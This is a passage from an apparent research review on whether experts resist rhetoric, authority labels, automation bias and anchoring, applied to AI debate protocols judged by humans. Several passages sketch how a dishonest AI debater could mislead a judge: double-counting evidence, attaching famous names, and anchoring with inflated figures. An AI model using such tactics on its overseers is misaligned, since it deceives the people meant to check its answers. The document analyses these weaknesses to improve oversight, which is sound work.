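The best-known evidence that expertise doesn't protect judges from rhetoric comes from a lecture on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education". Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly (1973) hired a distinguished-looking actor, gave him an impressive fictitious biography as "Dr. Fox" and had him deliver an hour of double talk, contradictions and irrelevant jokes, with half an hour for discussion. Armstrong (1980), in *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige*, reports that 55 people attended over three occasions, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators. In questionnaires, they described the talk as clear and stimulating, and nobody realised it was nonsense.

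The study had no control group. Nobody heard the same actor give a real lecture, or a dull speaker deliver the same nonsense, so the questionnaires can't show how much the actor's manner affected the audience's answers.

The audience also probably weren't experts in the topic. Knight's *The Dr. Fox Effect* gives the original hypothesis, which concerned "experienced students participating in a new learning situation", so the material was supposed to be unfamiliar. Armstrong's "Dr. Fox hypothesis" makes a much bolder claim, because it concerns messages in the listener's area of expertise. Psychiatrists and educators may know how physicians learn, but few are likely to know game theory. They had plenty of time to question the speaker, but they probably lacked the knowledge to tell that his answers made no sense.

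Peer and Babad, in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*, repeated the study with the original video and concluded that it did not demonstrate "educational seduction", in which a charming speaker makes people believe they have learned something when they haven't. The 1973 questionnaires are consistent with this conclusion, since an audience can enjoy a talk and call it stimulating without believing that it taught them anything.

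Discover's *Boys and girls please open your textbooks to page 69* reproduces the abstract of a later experiment that varied content and delivery separately. In it, 207 students watched lectures that differed in how much content they covered and how "seductive" the delivery was, then rated the lecture and took a 26-item test. The ratings reflected the amount of content only when the delivery was flat. A debate judge with the same weakness could tell a full argument from an empty one only if both debaters presented poorly.

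But the students who watched the seductive lectures also scored higher on the test. Lively delivery seems to have helped them learn, perhaps because they paid more attention. Debate judges trained to ignore delivery entirely might therefore understand less. The experiment had no expert group, so it can't show whether specialists would have kept track of the content.

### Management professors and plain English

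In Armstrong's own experiment, people judged work in their own field. He rewrote the concluding sections of four published papers to make them easier to read, by shortening sentences, replacing difficult words and cutting words he considered unnecessary. He also wrote a harder version for two of the papers. Thirty-two management professors at Wharton, New York University and Columbia each read one version of every passage and rated the competence of the research from 1 to 7. Over 87% of them had refereed journal articles.

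| Topic of the paper | Easy version | Original | Difficult version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping across stores and retail growth | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Payments for answering mail surveys | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Marketing of professional services | 3.5 | 3.6 | none |
| When to leave a queue | 2.9 | 4.6 | none |

The easy versions averaged 3.3 and the originals 4.1. Armstrong calls this "modest" support, because the sample was small and had only four passages. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the queueing paper, where the plain version scored 1.7 points lower than the original, compared with only 0.1 lower for the paper about professional services.

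Both difficult versions scored slightly below the originals, so the ratings also don't show that harder prose always scores higher. Armstrong (1989) therefore revised his claim in *Readability and Prestige in Scientific Journals*, proposing a threshold of difficulty below which prose doesn't look like science and above which extra difficulty brings no benefit. He also cited a follow-up by Tracy and Lee in which MBA students rated harder passages as more competent (*p* < .001).

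Evidence from whole journals is weaker. In Armstrong's 1980 survey, 20 academics tended to rate management journals as more prestigious if they were harder to read (a correlation of 0.67 across ten journals). But prestigious journals may publish work on harder topics. When Hartley, Trueman and Meadows combined several such studies, the average correlation between ease of reading and prestige, weighted by study size, was only −0.05. Armstrong preferred the unweighted average, which was −0.24.

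The professors knew their subject, but they had almost nothing to check. A concluding section does not contain the data or the methods, so even an excellent referee would have struggled to judge from it whether the research was competent. The writing was one of the few clues they had. The professors seem to have partly recognised this, as their average confidence in their ratings was 4.3 out of 7.

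The rewriting may also have changed more than style. Armstrong generally cut adverbs and adjectives, and some of those may have been qualifications that a careful researcher would keep. The experiment shows that professors can be swayed by style, but because Armstrong did not test laypeople, it can't show whether professors are swayed more or less than laypeople are.

### Six seconds of piano

Tsay (2013) appeared to show professional musicians failing at a skill central to their work. She asked people to pick the winners of ten international classical music competitions, most of them for piano, from six-second clips of the top three finalists in each. *Sight-over-sound judgments of music performances are replicable effects with limited interpretability* (Mehr, Scannell and Winner, 2018) reports that both musicians and laypeople believe sound should matter more than sight, yet people in Tsay's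 study identified the winners accurately only when the videos were silent.

Tsay had tested that belief by offering participants money for correct guesses. *When eyes outvote ears* reports that the bonus was smaller if they chose video with sound instead of either one alone. Most participants (58.5%) chose sound alone, and only 27.4% accepted the smaller bonus to get both.

Musicians normally hear a whole performance before they judge it, and a six-second clip gives them very little to judge by. The finalists had all got through earlier rounds, so the differences in their playing were presumably small, and a short clip may not include the passages where they differed.

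The correct answer in this experiment was also a verdict by a jury that could see the players. If a dramatic manner swayed the jurors, silent video would help people predict their decision without revealing who played best. The comparison therefore measures how well people can predict a jury's verdict from different information. Measuring the effect of a visual cue would instead require pairing the same sound with different pictures. Behne and Wöllner ran that kind of test, and *Sight-over-sound effect depends on interaction between evaluators' musical experience and auditory-visual integration* cites them as finding that changing the video can alter ratings of an identical recording.

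Replications of Tsay's work have had mixed results. Mehr and colleagues reproduced her main finding with a large sample. But when people had to choose between comparable performances in other videos, their accuracy was at or below chance. *Musical Novices Are Unable to Judge Musical Quality from Brief Video Clips* reports a failed replication of a related experiment that Tsay published in 2014. The study that cites Behne and Wöllner used recordings of Japanese brass band competitions and found that the effect depended partly on the evaluators' musical experience. These results make it hard to claim that expert musicians generally rely more on what they see than on what they hear.

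Tsay's method might still be useful for debate. Researchers could train a model to predict expert verdicts from the presentation of the arguments alone, without their substance. If it predicted the verdicts well, either the better arguments were also better presented or the experts were rewarding presentation. To find out which, researchers could swap the presentation between the two sides and see whether the experts' verdicts changed.

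### Repeating what people know to be false

People are more likely to believe a statement they have seen before, a tendency known as the illusory truth effect. In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made false statements more believable even when participants knew the right answer. They used both general estimates of what people know and a check of what each participant knew. Psychologists had previously assumed that knowledge limits the effect, so that no amount of repetition would convince someone who knows better that the Atlantic is the largest ocean.

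This result casts doubt on the idea that experts are safe when they can check a claim. Participants had the knowledge they needed, such as which ocean is largest, and could recall it in a moment without any data, but they did not always use it. Fazio and colleagues call this "knowledge neglect".

How much this should worry people who hire experts depends on the order in which the mind uses knowledge and fluency. Suppose *K* is the probability of recalling the relevant fact, *F* the probability of relying on fluency, and *G* the probability of guessing "true" when neither helps. If people consult their knowledge first, they accept a false statement with probability

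(1 − *K*)[*F* + (1 − *F*)*G*]

If fluency comes first and can pre-empt the search for knowledge, the probability is

*F* + (1 − *F*)(1 − *K*)*G*

The table below uses invented values. Repetition raises *F* from 0.1 to 0.3, *G* is 0.5, and *K* is 0.2 for the layperson and 0.9 for the expert.

| Judge | Accepts the falsehood, knowledge first | Accepts the falsehood, fluency first |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 44% rising to 52% | 46% rising to 58% |
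| Expert | 5.5% rising to 6.5% | 14.5% rising to 33.5% |

Repetition hardly affects experts if they consult their knowledge before relying on fluency. If they rely on fluency first, repetition affects them more than laypeople, by 19 points compared with 12, because laypeople would often have accepted the falsehood anyway by guessing, while experts would usually have rejected it. Experts are still right more often than laypeople in every case.

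Fazio and colleagues found that the fluency-first model fitted their data better. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) argues that this comparison was unfair to the knowledge-first model, which could not separate fluency from guessing and assumed that people recall the fact that refutes a false statement as easily as the fact that confirms a true one. A corrected version fitted the existing data about as well as the fluency-first model. Two new experiments with 324 people included obviously false statements, for which the models' predictions differ most, and the results favoured the knowledge-first model. The paper does not settle why the earlier results were different.

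If the newer result holds, a debater would gain little by repeating a blatant error to a specialist, but more by repeating a subtle one, where the specialist has to work to recall why the claim is wrong. None of this was tested on specialists, though. Knowing a general fact, such as that the Pacific is larger than the Atlantic, isn't the same as expertise in geography, and experts may retrieve their knowledge more easily because they use it daily.

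### Is checking the whole explanation?

The evidence that experts resist rhetoric when they can check the argument comes from comparing separate studies. None of these experiments gave some experts the means to check an argument and withheld them from others. The experiments also differed in their cues and questions, so other explanations would also fit the results.

Alternatively, experts may be good at spotting an irrelevant addition but bad at resisting a style that runs through the whole text. Neuroscientists could dismiss the sentence about the frontal lobe, but Armstrong's professors had no such sentence to dismiss because he had changed the prose throughout. Debate training would be more likely to produce rhetoric that runs through the whole text, since a debater whose judge penalises irrelevant additions will learn to stop making them. If this explanation is right, giving experts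 more time and data might not protect them much.

The experiments also differ in their comparison groups. The studies of neuroscience explanations and Eriksson's experiment compared people with different amounts or kinds of training, and both found smaller cue effects among people equipped to see through the cue. The Dr. Fox lecture and Armstrong's experiment had no lay group. They are good evidence that educated people and professors are not immune to such cues, but they don't show that expertise fails to reduce the effect.

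A direct test would give specialists and laypeople the same pairs of arguments, with the rhetorical cue appearing equally often on each side. Some judges would also receive the underlying data and enough time to use it. If experts resist rhetoric because they check the claims, the cue should sway them much less than laypeople when they have the data, and about as much when they don't. Testing both irrelevant additions and changes of style would show whether the type of rhetoric also matters.

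## Experiments with professionals on authority and source labels

Journal referees can check far more than Armstrong's professors could, because they read the whole paper and not just its concluding section. If experts rely on presentation only when they can't check the work, the author's name should make little difference to referees. Experiments on this give professionals a task from their own field and change only the stated source of the work or advice. Expertise does not remove the effect of the label. Professionals who believe that advice comes from an AI system sometimes defer to it, leaving its errors uncorrected, and sometimes ignore it when it is informative.

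### The name on a manuscript

Vernon Smith, who won the 2002 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua 42. For *Nobel and novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues had the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* send the paper to reviewers with only Smith's name on it, only Inoua's, or neither. The reviewers had all recently published in finance journals. They couldn't look up who wrote the paper, because nobody had yet posted or presented it.

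The table covers the 313 reports from reviewers whose invitation named no author, so they agreed to review the paper before they knew who wrote it.

| Author shown | Reports | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept | Agree that the data support the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 101 | 65% | 25% | 10% | 21% |
| None | 110 | 48% | 28% | 24% | 36% |
| Smith | 102 | 23% | 19% | 59% | 58% |

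The last column gives the most reason to doubt that checking protects experts. Every reviewer had the same data and conclusions, yet the share who thought the data supported the conclusions nearly tripled when the name changed from Inoua to Smith. Smith's name also raised ratings of the figures and tables. Reviewers might reasonably use an author's record to judge how carefully the author handled the data, but they can see for themselves whether a figure is appropriate.

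If any recommendation other than "reject" counts as a verdict for the paper, 35% of reviewers favored it under Inoua's name and 77% under Smith's. Half the difference is 21 percentage points, which corresponds to a cue weight of about 0.93 in the log-odds model used earlier. Most of the illustrations assumed 0.35. The weight already accounts for how closely divided reviewers were on the paper when no name appeared, with 52% in favor.

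The effect of the author's name on assessments did not vary with reviewers' experience, which Huber and colleagues measured by citations, two publication indices and academic age. With about 100 reports per version, however, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between junior and senior reviewers. It also used a single manuscript, and nobody knows what the right verdict on it was. The experiment therefore measured how a cue affected experts, but not how accurate they were or whether the name would have impressed laypeople more.

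Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly divided the programme committee of a conference on web search and data mining into two groups. One group could see authors' names and affiliations (single-blind review) and the other could not (double-blind review). Each paper went to two reviewers from each group. Seeing the names and affiliations multiplied the odds of a positive recommendation by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. If a paper's chance of a positive review was 50% without them, these effects would raise it to 62%, 61% and 68%.

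For comparison, showing Smith's name instead of no name multiplied the finance paper's odds of avoiding a "reject" by about 3.2. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the outcomes differ and Smith, unlike most famous authors, is a Nobel laureate.

The conference experiment also has a weakness that Huber and colleagues avoided. Its reviewers bid for the papers they wanted to review, and the single-blind group could see the authors' names while bidding. That group bid for about 22% fewer papers than the double-blind group and favoured those from top institutions. A single-blind reviewer might therefore have been assigned a paper because they admired the author's earlier work, while the double-blind reviewer of the same paper had chosen it for its topic. Tomkins and colleagues acknowledge this, and *The role of author identities in peer review* (2023) notes that other researchers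 have raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods.

Tomkins and colleagues also describe an older study, in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve published psychology papers, under invented names and institutions, to the journals that had printed them. Editors or reviewers recognised three. The journals rejected eight of the nine that went through full review, often for serious methodological flaws. These rejections are weaker evidence of prestige bias than they appear, because Peters and Ceci had no comparison group of papers resubmitted under prestigious names, and reviewers disagree so much that many papers would fail a second time anyway. When the machine learning conference NIPS ran two parallel reviews of some submissions, the results implied that only 38–64% of accepted papers would be accepted again.

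Okike and colleagues ran a better-controlled test using a fabricated study of communication in operating theatres, attributed to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. Among the 119 reviewers who completed a report, those who saw the names were significantly more favourable towards the study.

Other experiments found much smaller effects. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists from six disciplines to rate abstracts, and varied whether the listed author came from a high-status country or university. The labels made little difference. In an experiment at the *American Economic Review*, Blank randomly assigned 1,498 papers to single-blind or double-blind review. According to Tomkins and colleagues, the type of review made no significant difference for authors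 at the top or bottom institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers could see who they were.

Specialists may learn less from a university's name than from the name of a person whose work they know. Huber and colleagues kept the institution the same, varied only the person, and found a large effect. That can't be the whole explanation, since Tomkins and colleagues found effects for institutions too. *The present and future of peer review* (2025) says such biases depend heavily on context, and *Metrics and methods in the evaluation of prestige bias in peer review* points out that the few controlled studies can reach incompatible conclusions. Expertise does not guarantee that reviewers will ignore a name, but the finance paper probably shows close to the largest effect a name can have rather than a typical one.

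### A wrong mark from a machine

The quality of a finance paper is debatable, which may be why a name mattered. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave experts a much easier task. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student exercise from the teacher's own subject, with a list of which of the student's five answers were correct. Each exercise came with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. Half the teachers believed that a colleague had given the mark, and half believed that an AI system had.

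The harsh version had four correct answers, so the fair mark was 8. The lenient version had one, so the fair mark was 2. Goulas and colleagues measured how far the teachers' marks were from the fair mark.

| Suggested mark | Average gap, colleague's label | Average gap, AI label | Adjusted difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

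Teachers were more willing to leave a harsh mark alone if they thought it came from AI rather than a colleague. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and experience, the difference is 22% of the gap under the colleague's label. The raw averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%, so the estimate depends somewhat on the adjustment. When the mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference. The interval for that condition is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks, but a joint test of both conditions indicated that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was too harsh or too generous.

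This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The teachers could have found the right mark by counting the correct answers, but the label still affected their marks, even though they knew their subject and had the correct answers pointed out to them.

The effect is small compared with the error that remained under either label. The suggestion was always three points from the fair mark, and teachers' marks were still about 1.4 to 1.9 points off. Some teachers may have stayed close to the suggested 5 because it was there, but no group marked the work without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap the suggestion caused. Teachers may also have had their own ideas about fairness. In comments at the end, several mentioned illness, learning difficulties and family circumstances as things a mark should take into account.

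It is less clear why only harsh AI marks got extra deference. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people see strictness as a sign of competence and don't give lenient machines the same benefit of the doubt. A statistical analysis in the article attributes about 73% of the effect on harsh marks to perceived ability. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that the teachers rated AI as less able than a human colleague in both conditions. They gave these ratings after seeing the suggested mark and choosing their own, so Goulas and colleagues treat the analysis as suggestive.

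The effect on harsh marks was clear among teachers with postgraduate degrees, those under 51, those confident with technology and those who taught humanities. It was close to zero among science and mathematics teachers. Marking in the humanities leaves more room for judgement, so a suggested mark might influence teachers more there, even when they have a checklist. But the intervals for some of these groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues warn against reading much into the differences. Years of teaching experience made no significant difference.

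### Doctors who ignore good advice

Experts can also give too little weight to advice. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, tested 372 Danish primary care physicians on descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. For each of six patients, the physician estimated the probability of a bacterial infection, saw a positive or negative result, and estimated it again. Half saw results from a dipstick, the quick urine test they use routinely. The other half saw predictions from a hypothetical AI tool that used both a dipstick result and the patient's medical history.

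Huang and colleagues told both groups that their test was equally accurate, detecting 80% of infections and correctly clearing 60% of uninfected patients. A positive result should therefore double the odds of infection (80% divided by 40%), and a negative result should cut them to a third (20% divided by 60%). The physicians shifted their estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average after a dipstick result and by 41% less after an AI prediction.

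Part of the difference came from physicians who hardly used the AI tool. Of the physicians who saw the AI label, 34.1% moved their estimates by less than three points for most patients, compared with 6.7% of those who saw a dipstick result. Physicians who ignored the tool tended to write that they didn't trust it or couldn't see how it worked, while those who used it mentioned its accuracy or the additional data behind it. The two groups were similar on the available measures of prescribing quality, so it would be wrong to assume that only weaker doctors ignored the tool.

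Physicians also gave more weight to dipstick results than to the AI tool's. Huang and colleagues estimated these weights on a scale where 1 is correct. The dipstick's weights were 1.07 for a positive result and 1.12 for a negative one, and the AI tool's were 0.87 and 0.55. The table applies these weights to a patient whose chance of infection was 50% before the test.

| Result | Correct estimate | Typical estimate, dipstick | Typical estimate, AI |
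|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 67% | 68% | 65% |
| Negative | 25% | 23% | 35% |

With the dipstick, physicians came close to the correct answer for both positive and negative results. They learn in training that a negative dipstick result is good evidence against infection, and they applied that lesson. When the same two accuracy figures described an AI tool, they treated negative and positive results as equally informative, and this error persisted among the physicians who did use the tool. The error also affected treatment, since physicians shown the AI label were 15 percentage points less likely to drop a planned antibiotic prescription after a negative result.

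These physicians interpreted a familiar test well, but not an unfamiliar one with the same properties. This looks like the fractionated expertise that Kahneman and Klein describe. A debate judge might likewise give the right weight to the kinds of evidence their field uses every day, but too little to equally strong evidence in a form they have rarely seen.

Some caution about the AI tool was reasonable, because it was hypothetical and physicians knew its accuracy only from what the experimenters told them. But distrust alone would not explain why physicians who used the tool gave its positive predictions as much weight as positive dipstick results and discounted only its negative predictions.

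In another part of the experiment, Huang and colleagues showed the physicians an AI prediction and a dipstick result together. They told some physicians that the AI had already used the dipstick result, so it added no new information, and told others that the two were independent. Both groups shifted their estimates by almost the same amount. For similar patients, a redundant positive dipstick result nearly doubled antibiotic prescriptions compared with the AI prediction alone.

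*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports related mistakes among professional radiologists. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but information about the patient's context did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions as independent of what they already knew, so they could count some of the same information twice.

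### Does more expertise reduce the harm?

None of these experiments compares specialists with laypeople. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) comes closer, with 47 professionally trained tutors and 48 people recruited online. Participants read tutors' messages praising students and judged whether the praise was effective, meaning sincere, specific and tied to the student's effort. Two senior tutors and a learning scientist had decided the right answers. Participants judged 20 messages without help and 20 under each of four designs that showed advice from GPT-4, a language model. The advice was right for 16 of every 20 messages.

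The table below averages over the four designs. The figures for messages where the AI was right follow from the participants' overall accuracy.

| Participants | Wrong where the AI was wrong, no advice | Wrong where the AI was wrong, with advice | Right where the AI was right, no advice | Right where the AI was right, with advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained tutors | 52% | 70% | 75% | 82% |
| Recruited online | 54% | 80% | 78% | 89% |

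Bad advice raised the tutors' error rate by 18 percentage points and the other group's by 26, so training seems to have reduced the harm by about a third. But the tutors also gained less from good advice, and because most of the advice was good, they were less accurate overall, at 71.6% compared with 75.5%. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 80%.

The tutors resembled a judge who gives cues little weight but understands the evidence no better than a layperson. Without advice, they were no more accurate than the people recruited online, all of whom had just taken a short lesson on effective praise. The tutors' greater resistance therefore probably didn't come from knowing more about praise. They may have been more confident in their own opinions, or the groups may have differed in some other way, such as age (the tutors were on average 17 years younger). The experiment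 is good evidence that professionals can be less deferential than laypeople, but it does little to show that knowledge is the reason.

A study of doctors gives even less reason to credit expertise. DHInsights, a health technology publication, reports experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas in which doctors saw patients whom an AI had classified by their sensitivity to a treatment. In one experiment the treatment had no effect, so patients recovered equally often with and without it. The doctors had the recovery records but didn't notice. They were apparently no better at spotting the AI's classification errors than laypeople in an earlier study by the same team. Medical knowledge may not help much with comparing recovery rates, so this could be another case where the experts' skills didn't match the task.

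### Deferring to a source and accepting an argument

Deferring to a source is different from being persuaded by an argument. A reviewer who trusts a paper because Smith wrote it is using Smith's earlier work as evidence of the new paper's quality, which can be sensible if good authors usually write good papers. An argument gives reasons that the judge can examine, and if one step is wrong, an opponent can show why. An opponent can do little to counter a judge's trust in a famous author beyond pointing out that famous people make mistakes.

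In practice the two overlap. Smith's name changed how reviewers rated the evidence as well as their final recommendation. Similarly, the *Consumer Reports* label changed what careful readers thought of an ambiguous description of an answering machine.

Some of these effects should mostly cancel in debate, because a judge who trusts or distrusts AI has no reason to apply that attitude to only one debater. Debate also differs from the teachers' task because somebody argues against each answer, whereas a teacher who saw a harsh mark of 5 had no one making the case for an 8. The teachers' task is closer to consultancy, in which one AI system argues for one answer unopposed. The 22% figure is therefore not an estimate of the effect on a teacher judging a debate.

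Distrust of AI could still matter if the judge has an opinion before the debate starts. Suppose a specialist gives the right answer a 30% chance, then reads a rebuttal that should multiply its odds by five, raising the estimate to 68%. If the specialist gives the rebuttal a weight of 0.55, as the Danish physicians gave negative AI predictions, the estimate rises only to 51%, and if they ignore the rebuttal, it stays at 30%. Such distrust matters more as debaters come to know more than the judge, because more of the judge's mistakes are then ones that only the debaters could correct.

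Debaters could easily exploit double counting. One could cite a review article and then cite a trial already included in the review as if it were separate support. If the trial doubles the odds of an answer that started at 50%, the judge should end at 67%, but counting it twice takes the judge to 80%. The honest debater can point out the overlap, though this may not be enough. Huang and colleagues told their physicians about the overlap directly, and it made almost no difference to the physicians' estimates.

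The result about famous names applies most directly to debate, because debaters can quote authorities in their arguments. Experts may even be easier to influence this way than laypeople, most of whom have never heard of Vernon Smith. Among researchers invited to review the finance paper, those with more citations responded more to Smith's name in the invitation, probably because they were more likely to recognise it. This affected only their willingness to review, not their assessments, but it shows how knowing a field can make a person more responsive to a cue. Debaters trained against a panel of specialists could learn which names impress that panel.

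Journals can deal with the problem by removing the author's name. A debate protocol could do something similar by having debaters describe a study's methods and results without saying who ran it. The judge would lose some information, since a laboratory's record helps predict whether its results will hold up. But that record is much weaker evidence for a claim when a debater has searched thousands of papers for a respected name to attach to it.

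## Tests inside and outside a professional's field

The Danish physicians interpreted dipstick results well but misread an AI tool that was just as accurate. Experts' resistance to irrelevant cues may be just as narrow. In the best test of this idea, American court judges ignored a politically charged detail when they interpreted a law, but were as divided as everyone else about climate change. Other experiments show that even in legal tasks, a random number can change the sentence a court judge gives. Knowing the subject seems to protect people on some tasks within their profession but not others.

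### Water in the desert

Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, tested 253 state court judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public for identity-protective cognition, the tendency to interpret information in ways that suit the values of one's social group.

Each participant decided two invented cases as if they were a court judge. In one, the law banned "depositing" junk or debris in a wildlife preserve, and the defendants had left 400 large, reusable water containers in the desert near the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving water for people crossing the border illegally, and the other half read that they were construction workers who would drink the water while building a fence to keep such people out. In the other case, a police officer had leaked confidential information to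 a family planning centre without knowing that this was a crime. Depending on the version, the centre either gave information about abortion services or counselled women on alternatives to abortion.

Neither detail affects whether a water container counts as debris under the law. But Kahan and colleagues expected the details to push people with different values in opposite directions, and among the public they did. Of the people who favoured social hierarchy and individual responsibility, 77% ruled against the aid workers and 41% against the construction workers. Among those who favoured equality and collective responsibility, the figures were 52% and 74%.

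The table shows how many percentage points more likely people were to find a violation when that verdict suited their values, with 95% margins of error.

| Group | Water case | Leak case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 29 ± 9 | 16 ± 9 | 22 ± 6 |
| Law students | 8 ± 20 | 15 ± 18 | 12 ± 14 |
| Lawyers | −1 ± 22 | 5 ± 19 | 2 ± 14 |
| Court judges | −6 ± 20 | −5 ± 14 | −5 ± 12 |

These figures are the full difference between the two versions of a case, so halving them makes them comparable with the cue effects given earlier. The public's average is then 11 points. The court judges' average is indistinguishable from zero, and the difference between the two groups is too large to attribute to chance.

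A small bias among the court judges is still possible. Kahan and colleagues calculated that their results were 20 times more likely if the court judges had no bias than if they had a 10-point bias, but less than three times more likely than if they had a 5-point bias.

Some of the apparent protection may also come from how strongly the professionals agreed. In the leak case, 82% to 95% of lawyers found a violation, depending on their values and the version they read. A cue that moves an evenly divided public by 16 points would move a group already at 87% by only about 7, well within the lawyers' margin of error. The water case is better evidence of protection. About a third of the lawyers found a violation there, so the cue that moved the public by 29 points should have moved them by about 27, but the top of their range is 21. Legal training therefore seems to have reduced the weight lawyers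 gave to the cue, as well as giving them a firmer view of the law.

The experiment measured how much a cue changed verdicts, but not how often the verdicts were right. Both laws were ambiguous, and the only evidence that either had a correct reading is that most lawyers and court judges chose the same one.

### The same people on climate change

Participants also rated how much danger global warming, nuclear power, legal marijuana and other such things posed to society. The lawyers and court judges divided substantially on these questions, along the same lines as the public. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training protects people only when they reason about the law.

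The two tests are less comparable than they look, because the researchers did not vary a cue in the risk questions. The answers show that court judges' beliefs correlate with their values, which could happen if people with different values read different newspapers. A stricter test would have given the court judges an argument about climate change and varied who was making it.

Still, the results make it unlikely that lawyers are simply better at thinking. Kahan and colleagues cite several studies in which the people who were best at careful analysis were the most politically divided on such issues, presumably because they were better at defending their side. They attribute the lawyers' resistance to pattern recognition instead. Years of cases teach lawyers which features of a dispute matter, much as practice teaches chess players what matters in a position, so they hardly notice who the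 defendant is. The legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called this "situation sense".

If that is right, engineers should be similarly resistant when they judge engineering. Kahan and colleagues suggest that the same is probably true of climate scientists judging climate science, but say that a study of the scientists themselves would be stronger evidence. Lawyers, however, learn to weigh two opposing arguments and to disregard whatever the rules make irrelevant, which is very close to what a debate judge does. Their resistance could come from this practice as much as from knowing the law. Most engineers and physicians get no such practice, so the result for lawyers may overstate how well other experts would do.

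The experiment helps only a little to separate these explanations. Kahan and colleagues considered whether people were protected by practice at being neutral, which court judges have and lawyers mostly lack. The lawyers did about as well as the court judges, which counts against that idea, but the margin of error on the difference was 19 points, and both groups had been trained to argue.

### Random numbers in sentencing

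The law also provides some of the clearest evidence of experts making errors in their own field. Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just considered. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences*, Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006) tested whether it affects legal professionals who know that the number means nothing.

*Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the experiments. Court judges and prosecutors with an average of 13 years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand for either three or nine months on probation, and were clearly told that the number was random. They said whether it was too low, too high or just right, and then chose a sentence. Those who saw the higher number gave longer sentences. In another experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by rolling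 dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine. Most (79%) said that the number was irrelevant to their decision, but it affected their sentences.

The effect can be large. In *Anchoring effect*, Mussweiler, Englich and Strack describe an earlier experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor and asked for a sentence of either 12 or 34 months. Experienced court judges who considered the higher demand gave sentences almost eight months longer than those who considered the lower one, which is about a third of the difference between the two demands.

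According to Englich, experienced court judges gave sentences just as biased as those of junior lawyers, and differed only in feeling much surer of their decisions.

These experiments generally didn't include laypeople, so they can't show whether legal training partly reduces anchoring. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants and found a substantial overall effect, although some of it may reflect a tendency to publish positive results. The paper found only preliminary evidence that legal expertise affects the size of the effect.

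In *Blinking on the Bench*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2007) reach a similar view of court judges in general, describing them as mostly intuitive decision makers who sometimes override their intuition by deliberating. They gave court judges the Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. According to Kahan and colleagues, about 250 state court judges averaged 1.23 correct answers, compared with about 0.65 for the public. In the legal problems, though, court judges could be distracted by absurd settlement demands, unrelated numeric caps and vivid facts, according to ABA Journal's *Judges Flunk Story Problem Test, Showing Intuitive Decision-Making*.

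Legal training may explain why a court judge would ignore the politics of a water container when interpreting a statute, but be influenced by a roll of the dice when choosing a sentence. It teaches people how to interpret a statute and what to leave out when they do, but gives much less guidance on turning the seriousness of a crime into a number of months. Bystranowski and colleagues describe a theory of jury awards in which people largely agree about how outrageous some conduct was, but disagree when they have to put a dollar amount on it. Something similar may happen when court judges choose a sentence.

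Court judges also get little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled intuition. Guthrie and colleagues cite an estimate that appeal courts overturn only about 3% of US federal trial court judgments, partly because few losers appeal and appeal courts defer to the trial court on many points. A court judge whose sentences are consistently too long may never find out.

A debate judge picks a winner, not a number, but anchoring could still decide debates about quantities. Suppose the debaters disagree about whether a treatment harms more than 5% of patients, and the judge is a physician who would have guessed 4%. The dishonest debater claims 10%. If the physician's estimate moves a third of the way towards that claim, it becomes 6% and the verdict flips. The opponent can answer with a lower number, but this may not cancel the effect. Englich reports that defence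 lawyers' own recommendations drift towards the prosecutor's demand, apparently without their noticing.

Numbers that people happen to see probably bias their judgment less. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, found a large anchoring effect overall but a smaller one or none for these incidental numbers. But a debate judge can't treat a debater's figure as incidental, because deciding whether it is too high is part of the job.

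### Court judges as judges of science

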